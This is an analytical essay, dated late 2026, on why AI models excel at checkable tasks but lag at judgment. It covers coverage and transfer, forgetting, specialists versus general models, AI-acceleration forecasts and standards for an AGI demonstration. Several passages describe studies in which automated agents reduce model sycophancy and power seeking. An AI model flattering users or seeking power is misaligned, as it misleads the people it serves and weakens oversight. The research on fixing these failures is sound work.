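During pre-training, a technique that appears in thousands of textbooks changes a model's weights far more than one that appears in two obscure papers, which barely changes them. This matters for later reinforcement learning, which needs an occasional success to build on. If the model hasn't learned from the data how to start a problem, all its attempts fail and the checker has no correct one to reward.

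In January 2026, Chollet and three colleagues combined the two explanations in *ARC Prize 2025*. They wrote that developers could reliably automate a task without new science if pre-training covered the necessary knowledge and the task gave feedback that a program could verify. They also made the stronger claim that models' reasoning depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not.

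This predicts that a model's success will depend on how closely a task resembles its training data, even if the task is checkable and easy for people. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model fits the prediction very well, since it solved well-scrambled boards but failed on nearly finished ones.

The automated safety researchers also relied heavily on known methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals followed a 2023 approach that trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they compared only one run of each kind. But the agents seem to have been able to move beyond the literature when required to. When the harness accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning sycophancy method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with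 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the more novel methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Whether the later ARC-AGI scores overturn the January claim depends on what "coverage" means. If it means having seen the same kind of task, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the claim, although training on similar games could have helped. The January report had placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Eight months later, Astra adapted to the ARC-AGI-3 games using fewer actions than people did.

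Coverage could also mean knowing general methods that apply to a new task, and the details of Astra's play fit this reading. ARC Prize describes how the model invented a compact algebraic shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order. In a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for the games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened. These are standard programming techniques, and Astra used them to turn an unfamiliar game into a familiar kind of problem.

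This helps explain why the same model can master the games but do disappointing office work. Once the player has found a game's rules, they can be written down exactly, but a designer's sense of how much to put in a chart can't. Still, if coverage includes every general method, it is hard to think of a result that would contradict the claim. The claim is useful for prediction only if someone specifies beforehand which methods a task requires and how common they are in the data.

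Two other results count against a simple version of the claim. *ARC Prize 2025* itself describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that has no pre-training and trains on one puzzle at a time. It solved 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1, so some of these puzzles need no outside knowledge, at least for a system built for them. Knowledge also isn't always enough. Two of the models in Epoch AI's research test already knew of the human method and still fell short.

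### How far training in one skill improves others

All of a model's skills share the same weights, so training it to write proofs also slightly changes how it writes letters. The change helps if both tasks use the same internal steps. For example, checking each claim before making the next is useful in both a proof and a tax return, but knowing many facts about prime numbers is useful only in the proof. If this transfer is limited, training with checkable rewards will make models much better at mathematics and programming without improving their other skills much.

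Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Most models that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as on how similar the tasks are.

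Transfer between areas also seems to depend on pre-training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six areas. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when the reinforcement learning covered other areas. They made meaningful gains in logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when they trained on those areas. Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, code and science are much more common in pre-training data. Training in one area may therefore help a model use knowledge it already has in another, but do little where that knowledge is missing.

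These experiments used models far smaller than today's best and mostly tested tasks with definite answers. They are good evidence that skill can spread from mathematics to science questions, but they provide little evidence about whether it can spread to choosing a research question or designing a clear chart.

Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when agents tried to improve only one benchmark for a failure, the resulting method did not generalize reliably. When agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, their methods generalized to an unseen benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Fixing one failure sometimes made another worse, so transfer can also be harmful.

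To limit misuse, the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered model's gain over its predecessor.

If hacking skill came mainly from reading about attacks, the loss should have been much larger. The most likely explanation is transfer from ordinary programming, since understanding exactly how a program works helps someone see how it could break. But this wasn't a controlled experiment on transfer. The filter may have missed some material, and ordinary code and its documentation contain many descriptions of bugs and how to fix them. Moonshot's other changes since the predecessor could also affect the comparison.

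Hacking resembles programming in its methods and in having a clear criterion for success. Judging research proposals resembles programming in neither way, and the newer models' failure to improve on TASTE is consistent with limited transfer. By late 2026, there was good evidence that training in one technical skill improves others, but much less evidence that it improves judgment.

### Fixed weights, notes and forgetting

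A person who works on something for a month learns things they couldn't write down for someone taking over. A model with fixed weights can't learn this way, so compared with a person who started at the same time, it should do relatively well on the first day and fall further behind each week.

A long context window postpones the problem. If an employee reads and hears 30,000 words of work-related language a day, or roughly 40,000 tokens, K2-Horizon's window of 512,000 tokens would fill in about 13 working days. The harness would then have to drop or summarize part of the record. A standard network also has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so using a long record takes more computation than using a short one.

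Notes take up less space than the full reasoning, but the model has to guess what will matter later. ARC Prize found Astra's notes exceptionally precise and dense, but the model did much worse when it had to rely on them than when the harness preserved its reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, the model also used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games it solved in both harnesses.

Notes work best when the important lessons are easy to write down. The automated safety researchers started a fresh session for every proposal and relied on a file of what they had tried and how it had scored. They also had a shared forum where agents read about one another's results. In a single sycophancy run without the forum, the best score was 17.1 percent, down from 23.3 percent with it. Claude Opus 5.5's improvement at Earthborne Rangers after ten playthroughs was also due to notes. In both cases the lessons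 were facts like "this method damaged the model" or "this card is weak", which are easier to write down than a house style.

The alternative is to keep training the weights after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Training on a client's preferences reduces the loss on examples of those preferences, but that loss doesn't measure how well the model does French or algebra. If a weight affects both the preferences and one of these skills, training will change it to fit the preferences, even if the skill gets worse.

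One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. Another, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), is to add a penalty:

total loss = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ over all weights i of F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θ_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing it. The penalty keeps weights that are important to the old task near their old values and lets the others move freely. A high λ protects old skills but limits how much the model can learn.

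In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues showed how severe forgetting can be. After they trained a small model on new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 89 percent. They then used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. This model learned just as much, and its general score fell by only 11 percent. Even an 11 percent loss would be unacceptable if it happened every time an assistant learned something.

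Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on demonstrations when both reached the same skill at a new task. Forgetting depended mainly on how much training had changed the model's outputs on the new task. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behavior. However, it needs a reward, and a program can rarely compute one from a client's unwritten preferences.

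Some systems avoid the problem by changing the model's weights only temporarily. In test-time training, a program trains a copy of the model on the examples in one puzzle, uses the copy for that puzzle and then discards it. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, this technique produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions, and the 2025 winner reached 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle. Changing the weights helped the system learn from very few examples, but nothing it learned was available for the next puzzle.

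In 2026, a second experiment by Chen and colleagues produced a promising result on lasting changes. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked Sonnet to fix all ten failures together. The harness rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the failures or had certain other side effects. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 percent.

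This shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can change a strong model's behavior without obvious damage in the areas tested. It falls short of learning on the job, because an automated audit scored every attempt and the model being changed wasn't learning from its own work. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks, which is the most important question for a system that keeps learning.

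### Which cause fits which failure

Most of the failures on ordinary work occurred on a first attempt, so fixed weights can't explain them. A person new to the job would notice that 22 percent of an experiment's results are blank and ask why. The table matches each kind of failure with its best-supported cause and an experiment that could show the match is wrong.

| Failure | Most likely cause | A test of this explanation |
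|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of questions, emphasis or style | No reliable reward in training and little feedback during the task | Let the model submit several drafts and see a client's score for each. If it doesn't improve, lack of feedback during the task isn't the main problem. |
| Missing its own mistakes | Training that rewards passing a grader | Reward one copy of a model for finding planted errors and another for finished work alone, then compare them on new kinds of errors. |
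| Crude visual and spatial work | Thin coverage of how professionals build 3D models and drawings | Add such records to pre-training without adding new rewards. |
| Losing track during a long day | Loss of information between steps | Run the same simulated workday with preserved reasoning and with notes alone. |
| Little improvement over weeks | Fixed weights | Keep three copies in the same job, one with notes, one with updated weights and one with both. |

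The explanation for visual work is the least certain, because those scores rose quickly in 2026 and developers haven't said what they changed. The explanation for poor judgment has more support, but it combines the effect of training with checkable rewards and the effect of having a score during the task. Researchers could separate these by training one copy of a model with checkable rewards and leaving another without them, then testing both with and without a score. If having a score during the task made most of the difference, a better harness might solve much of the problem without new training.

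A larger experiment could separate the effects of rewards, coverage and transfer. Researchers would choose a field that a base model knows little about and train four copies of the model: one with extra text about the field, one with checkable rewards in it, one with both and one with neither. They would then test all four on that field, a neighboring field and office work that people judge. If coverage is the main limit, rewards alone should achieve little. If transfer is the main limit, the copy with both should excel in the chosen field but be no better than the others at the office work. The leading developers publish too little for outsiders to run this test on their models, but the K2 Team's documented training process would be a good starting point.

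## Whether one system can have both

Current training makes models very skilled at tasks where a program can check the answer and much less skilled at others. Developers may overcome this unevenness as they find better rewards and data, or there may be a tradeoff between skill and breadth. The answer depends partly on what we mean by one system having both.

### Four meanings of "combine"

Skill and generality can come together in at least four ways:

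- A single set of weights has both, so the same network proves theorems and plans weddings.
- A general model calls specialist programs. For example, a chatbot sends a chess position to Stockfish and passes on the move.
- A general model builds a specialist when it needs one, perhaps by writing a chess engine or training a small network on weather records.
- Several models with different strengths work as a team, and a person or another model decides which of them does what.

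A club player who consults the chess engine Stockfish on a phone would beat Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player ever. Anyone who only wants good moves can treat the player and the phone as one superhuman player. But it would be odd to say that the club player had become good at chess, since a nine-year-old with the same phone would win just as often.

The example of the nine-year-old suggests testing an AI system by keeping its specialist program and replacing the general model in charge of it with a weaker one. If the results stay the same, the skill lies in the program. If they get much worse, the general model was contributing. Either way the whole system has the skill, which is enough for a customer whose task the program covers. A customer whose task has no such program needs to know what the model can do alone.

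Using a specialist well also requires a model to recognize when one would help, give it the problem in the right form, and notice when the answer makes no sense. The language model that kept failing a chess exercise had already loaded a chess library that could have checked its positions.

A system deserves more credit for building a specialist than for borrowing one. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves, but building Deep Blue took skill that a nine-year-old doesn't have. Models can already do some of this work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games. However, someone building a chess engine can measure progress by counting wins, while there is no similar measure of whether a chart is tasteful. Building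 specialists therefore helps least with abilities like chart design, which are the ones models lack most.

### General models overtaking specialists

The case for a single network having both is that general models have already overtaken specialists in some fields, that one training method works in many fields, and that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement.

The clearest example of general models overtaking specialists comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialist systems: AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days.

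A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. General models have since worked on famous research problems.

The model was general only in a qualified sense, because Google DeepMind had prepared it for the contest with a curated set of good solutions and some advice on approaching olympiad problems. But this preparation no longer required a separate system that could do nothing else.

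The claim about training methods is also well supported, within limits. Training with checkable rewards works for proofs, programs, physics calculations and games, so a developer who wants skill in another field can use the same kind of network but needs problems from that field and a way to check the answers. Stockfish's programmers had no comparable way to extend their chess program to proteins. But nobody has shown that the method works nearly as well when answers can't be scored reliably.

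### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

If AI speeds up its own improvement, the remaining weaknesses might not last long. This is the reasoning behind the November 2026 forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its AI 2027 scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
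- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

All the forecasters now expect the researcher to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of the expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Their most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

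Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
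| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI-driven progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

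The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods depend on evidence from one company. The full model also gives later dates if its runs have to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other labs. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is only about 1.3-fold. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

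The forecasters also changed their minds quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Their most aggressive forecast at the time put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 percent. When a noisy measurement is that unlikely under a model, the model or the measurement may be wrong, and the November update attributes the discrepancy mainly to the model.

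Lifland and Kokotajlo's track record suggests that progress will be a little slower than they forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

Much depends on whether the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the work that produces still better AI. If it does, Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But bottlenecks could limit compounding. Kwa, a METR researcher, models a case in which research other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If non-coding research takes half of everyone's time, even instantaneous coding can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and METR found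 no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

The larger gap in the argument is between the two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher could be narrow, since it only has to do one job. The forecast that AI will soon surpass experts in every other office job depends on AI researchers solving whatever makes models weak at those jobs. They might, because learning from a few examples and remembering what was learned are research problems too. But most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it mainly shows that models are improving faster where they were already strong.

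### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against aiming for one general system. It extends co-author Yann LeCun's argument that people aren't general either. A learning system does well by making assumptions that suit its problems. If its computing power is limited, it will usually gain more by using all of it on one task than by covering many unrelated ones. Goldfeder and colleagues compare this to ecology, where a generalist species has traits suited to many environments but never the best combination for any one of them.

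Their main example is AlphaFold, which transformed the prediction of protein structures because its designers built and trained it for that task. They conclude that we should not want the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry. They accept the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. They think developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein system, but the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins.

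This argument is sound when the generalist and the specialist have equal budgets, but they rarely do. Developers spend far more on training a leading language model than nearly anyone spends on a specialist scientific model. The argument also compares the generalist with the best program, but superhuman skill only requires beating the best people. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves point out that Carlsen is bad at chess by the standards of computers. If the best specialist program is that far ahead of the best person, a general model could lose to it every time and still be superhuman.

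Their more specific worry is "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Let g_A be the direction in which a change to the weights raises the loss on task A fastest, and g_B the same for task B. A small training step of size η on task B changes the weights by −η g_B, so it changes the loss on task A by approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

If the two directions mostly agree, their dot product is positive and training on B also improves A. If they are at right angles, A stays about the same. A gets worse only when the tasks require opposite changes to the same weights. Whether two skills compete therefore depends on the pair and has to be tested.

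Experiments show that models can lose much of their earlier ability when developers train them on new material alone. Trade-offs seem much smaller among finished models, where those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. The K2 Team merged five specialist copies into one model and kept most of what each had gained. The best current sign of a trade-off is that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misreads what a user wants. However, its training may only have improved the first ability and neglected the second.

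Goldfeder and colleagues see further support for specialization in models that send each input through only some of their weights, a design called mixture of experts. They call this internal specialization and exempt systems that achieve it from their laundry argument. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 6 percent of its weights for any one token, but it is still one model that one company can train and one customer can use. If a single network can contain many specialized parts, the case for specialization is not an argument against one system having both superhuman skill and human-level generality.

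The goal they propose instead, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that could learn to outperform people at anything they can do and to do useful tasks they can't. No person could meet that standard, so such a system would be more general, in the ordinary sense of the word, than any human. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Their real disagreement with the other camp is about whether a system should have all its skills at once or acquire them as needed.

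Even if skills don't conflict, one system may not acquire them all, because developers improve what they can measure. An ability that nobody measures will improve only if training on something else happens to help, so it could lag even while every published score rises. This is the most serious objection to extrapolating from current progress, but the lag probably wouldn't last indefinitely. Once customers complain about a weakness, somebody has a reason to build a test for it, and models have improved quickly at freelance projects since researchers began measuring their performance on them. The abilities most likely to lag are those with slow feedback, such as choosing a research direction whose value becomes clear only after several years.

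### Protein design with and without specialists

OpenAI's protein work tests the laundry argument almost directly. In early 2025 the company had a separate protein model, GPT-4b micro, trained on protein sequences and interactions. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI had not decided whether to build the technology into its reasoning models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design protein shapes and sequences with reasoning and code.

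In one example, the model had to design a small protein that would attach to IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. It first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and building blocks that would support that arrangement. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models seem to draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. If so, the model's broad knowledge contributed to its skill at protein design rather than limiting it.

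For the laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to make. The protein company Onava then tested 322 designs against five targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 35 of them, or 10.9 percent, attached to the right target. Two targets accounted for 26 of the successes, and one target had only one.

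| Test | OpenAI's model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bind a target, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Protein built around a fixed feature, on a computer | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Protein with a specified overall fold, on a computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein, on a computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

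凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) notes that RFdiffusion's 19 percent comes from its original paper. The two laboratory results therefore come from separate experiments with partly different targets. RFdiffusion also designs only the shape and leaves the sequence to another program, so the use of specialist programs doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair. Specialist models have also improved since that paper. ByteDance's *SeedProteo* (2025), for instance, reported the highest success rates in computer tests among open-source methods for designing binders.

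In a second round, OpenAI's models rewrote parts of proteins that were already known to bind. Of 182 new versions of six small antibodies, 128 (70 percent) attached to their target, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies (66 percent) could still bind. These rates are much higher because the hardest part of the problem was already solved in the starting structures.

On the computer tests, the internal model did better than specialists at several tasks, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at building a protein around a fixed feature. The models remain weak at AlphaFold's specialty, predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. oaoage reports that memorized data may have affected some of the benchmarks.

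So a general model can now compete with specialist models at part of a job that seemed ideal for specialization. But the laboratory result came from a system that included specialist models, and we can't tell how much GPT-6.2 contributed without running the same pipeline with a weaker general model in its place. Comparison with humans is also difficult, because nobody can design such proteins by thought alone, and the experts a model would have to beat use RFdiffusion themselves.

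### Hurricanes and chess

A specialized model still has the advantage in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on records of the atmosphere and past storms. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) found that through September 6 the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days.

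The center's forecasters use AI models, then decide what to tell the public. They are generalists with a superhuman tool, like the club player with the phone, except that their own judgment still matters a great deal. A language model could take over some of their work by calling the hurricane model. Together, the two models would predict storm paths better than the official forecasters, but a much weaker language model would get the same predicted path, so the skill at predicting paths would come entirely from the hurricane model.

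Chess shows the widest gap between general models and specialists. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one-half. The best engines have ratings of around 3,600 on computer lists, and Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882. If the two scales were equivalent, which they only roughly are, Carlsen at that peak would score about 1.6 points in 100 games.

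In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its rating at about 1,200. A player with that rating would be expected to score about one point in 16,000 games against him. The result shows that a model could be very good at mathematics for its time and still be weaker at chess than a decent club player. It is too old to show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would play, since models have become far better at other games since then.

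Neither the type of network nor its size caused this weakness. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network language models use, on 10 million games that Stockfish had evaluated. Without searching ahead, it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones. It had 270 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model. A language model is large enough to learn strong chess, but its developer has to decide that chess is worth the training.

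### Pooling uneven models

If models have different strengths, a team of them might handle a wider range of tasks than any one alone. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues tested this at Brookhaven National Laboratory in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), using 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. A model proposed ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of acceptable ideas.

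Mathur and colleagues tried several ways of pooling models:

- A router sent every question in a field to the model with the best score in that field. It matched or beat the best single model in every field.
- The five best models took turns adding ideas to a shared list. This team also beat every single model, even when its weaker members contributed more often.
- A team drawn from five different companies did worse than the best single model.
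- In the most successful version, the five best models each proposed an idea at every step and another model picked one.

The router's success means little, because its designers chose the model for each field using scores from the same benchmark, which guaranteed that it would match or beat any single model on those scores. The teams that took turns are better evidence, but the benchmark suits them unusually well. A single model's run ends when it starts repeating itself, and a different model is likely to have different habits, so switching models likely delays repetition. The test also rewards the number of ideas and requires little coherence, so a higher score doesn't mean the teams had better ideas. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

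The failure of the mixed-company team is more informative because it shows that adding variety didn't help when it meant including weaker members. A team can fill a gap only if at least one member has the missing ability and the others recognize that member's contribution. If models share the same weaknesses, as the six systems profiled by Prunty and colleagues mostly did, combining them won't produce a good planner.

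### What is possible and what current methods will reach

No known principle prevents one system from having both properties. Suppose someone had a network with human-level generality and another with superhuman skill at chess. They could combine them into one larger network and add a small part that sends chess positions to the chess network and everything else to the general one. The result would have both properties and need little more storage than the original two combined. The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't rule this out, since the network only has to handle chess and the tasks people do.

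The construction is clumsy, and a developer would want the skills to support one another. But it shows that combining the two properties is the easier part. The harder part is to make the rest of a model's abilities as good as a person's without losing the superhuman skills that models already have in several fields. The evidence of weak judgment, unreliable self-checking and poor learning on the job is directly relevant to that task, far more so than the evidence that specialists are more efficient.

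Whether current methods will produce a system with both is much less certain. The rapid rise in scores on freelance projects and unfamiliar games is good evidence that more training and better harnesses can fix many weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to score, or about lessons that take months to learn and can't be written down in a note. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* acknowledged that there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively and that its forecasts had to rely partly on intuition.

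Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 even if current methods are not enough, because their forecast allows for automated researchers to invent new ones, perhaps including a way for a model to keep learning without forgetting. The forecast also doesn't require a single set of weights, since a collection of AIs that together automated all white-collar work would satisfy it. A general model that calls specialists, and builds new ones when it can, seems likely to arrive sooner than a single network that does everything itself, because developers can add a hurricane model to a system without teaching the language model about the weather.

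## What a demonstration would need to show

Some people in the industry think AI has already reached human-level generality. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra to reporters and told them, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

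Brockman was the more cautious of the two. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term AGI no longer affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing". He thought Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold.

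Huang gave no definition of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips that trained Astra. This financial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make Huang wrong. He had also announced AGI earlier in the year for a different reason, the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

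A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. It found that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that many of the proposed tests had not been tried on Astra. For Turing's test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which a language model can't attempt without a robot. OpenAI reported scores of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, two benchmarks of professional work.

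People who disagree about the definition of AGI can still agree on what would make a claim convincing. The strong claim considered here is that a single system has both human-level generality and superhuman skill.

### How a claim can mislead

The easiest way to exaggerate generality is to combine the best results of different systems. Suppose each of a company's five models passes a different two of ten tests. The company can truthfully say that its models pass all ten, although no single model passes more than two. Crediting GPT-6 Astra with the internal model's Navier–Stokes proof would be the same mistake.

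The harness and settings can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses, and the scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. Testers should therefore name the model, harness and settings in advance and use the same ones for every task. A team of models can count as one system if the developer fixes in advance how the team divides the work.

A system can have a high average score and still lack an ability, so it also needs to reach a floor, a minimum score on its weakest ability. The human median would be too high a floor, because few people would reach it on every ability. Suppose people's scores on ten abilities follow bell curves and any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that a person is above the median on all ten would then be one in 11 (for n abilities, it is 1/(n + 1)), and the typical person's weakest ability would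 be at about the 14th percentile. A sensible standard for showing that a system is as general as an ordinary adult would therefore be an average at the 50th percentile and no ability below about the 15th.

The tasks have to be new to the system, or a high score may reflect what its developer put in the training data. Testers can best prevent this by writing the tasks after the developer has fixed the weights and keeping the tasks private until the test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, thought Astra looked impressive, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the key question is how robust its new abilities are. Testers can measure this by changing details of a task and checking whether the system still succeeds.

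Evaluators should also count the experience a system needs to learn each task, including practice attempts, hints and written instructions. They should include the developer's preparation, because engineers who spend ten weeks adapting a system to each new job are doing much of the learning.

Human-level generality and superhuman skill need different comparison groups. To test generality, researchers need a representative sample of adults. But a sample of 1,000 adults would probably include no leading mathematician, so a system could beat all of them at mathematics and still be worse than many professionals. To test superhuman skill, researchers need to choose a field beforehand and compare the system with the best experts in that field, giving them the time and tools they normally use.

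The same system must pass both parts without retuning. Otherwise a developer could enter one version trained for proofs and another trained for office work. One precaution would be to mix the tasks from both parts in random order, so that an open problem in topology might follow a request to reorganize a budget.

A system that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Huxiu reports that the length of task Astra can do on its own falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. Many jobs require a success rate of at least 95 percent. If the odds of success keep falling by the same factor each time task length doubles, Astra would reach 95 percent only on tasks of up to about five minutes, though this is a rough estimate that extrapolates well beyond the two reported figures.

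Small risks also add up over time. A system with a 99 percent chance of getting through a working day without a serious mistake has an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 days without one. At 95 percent a day, the chance falls to 36 percent. Some mistakes become visible only after weeks. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so a proper test would need to include new human-run shops for comparison.

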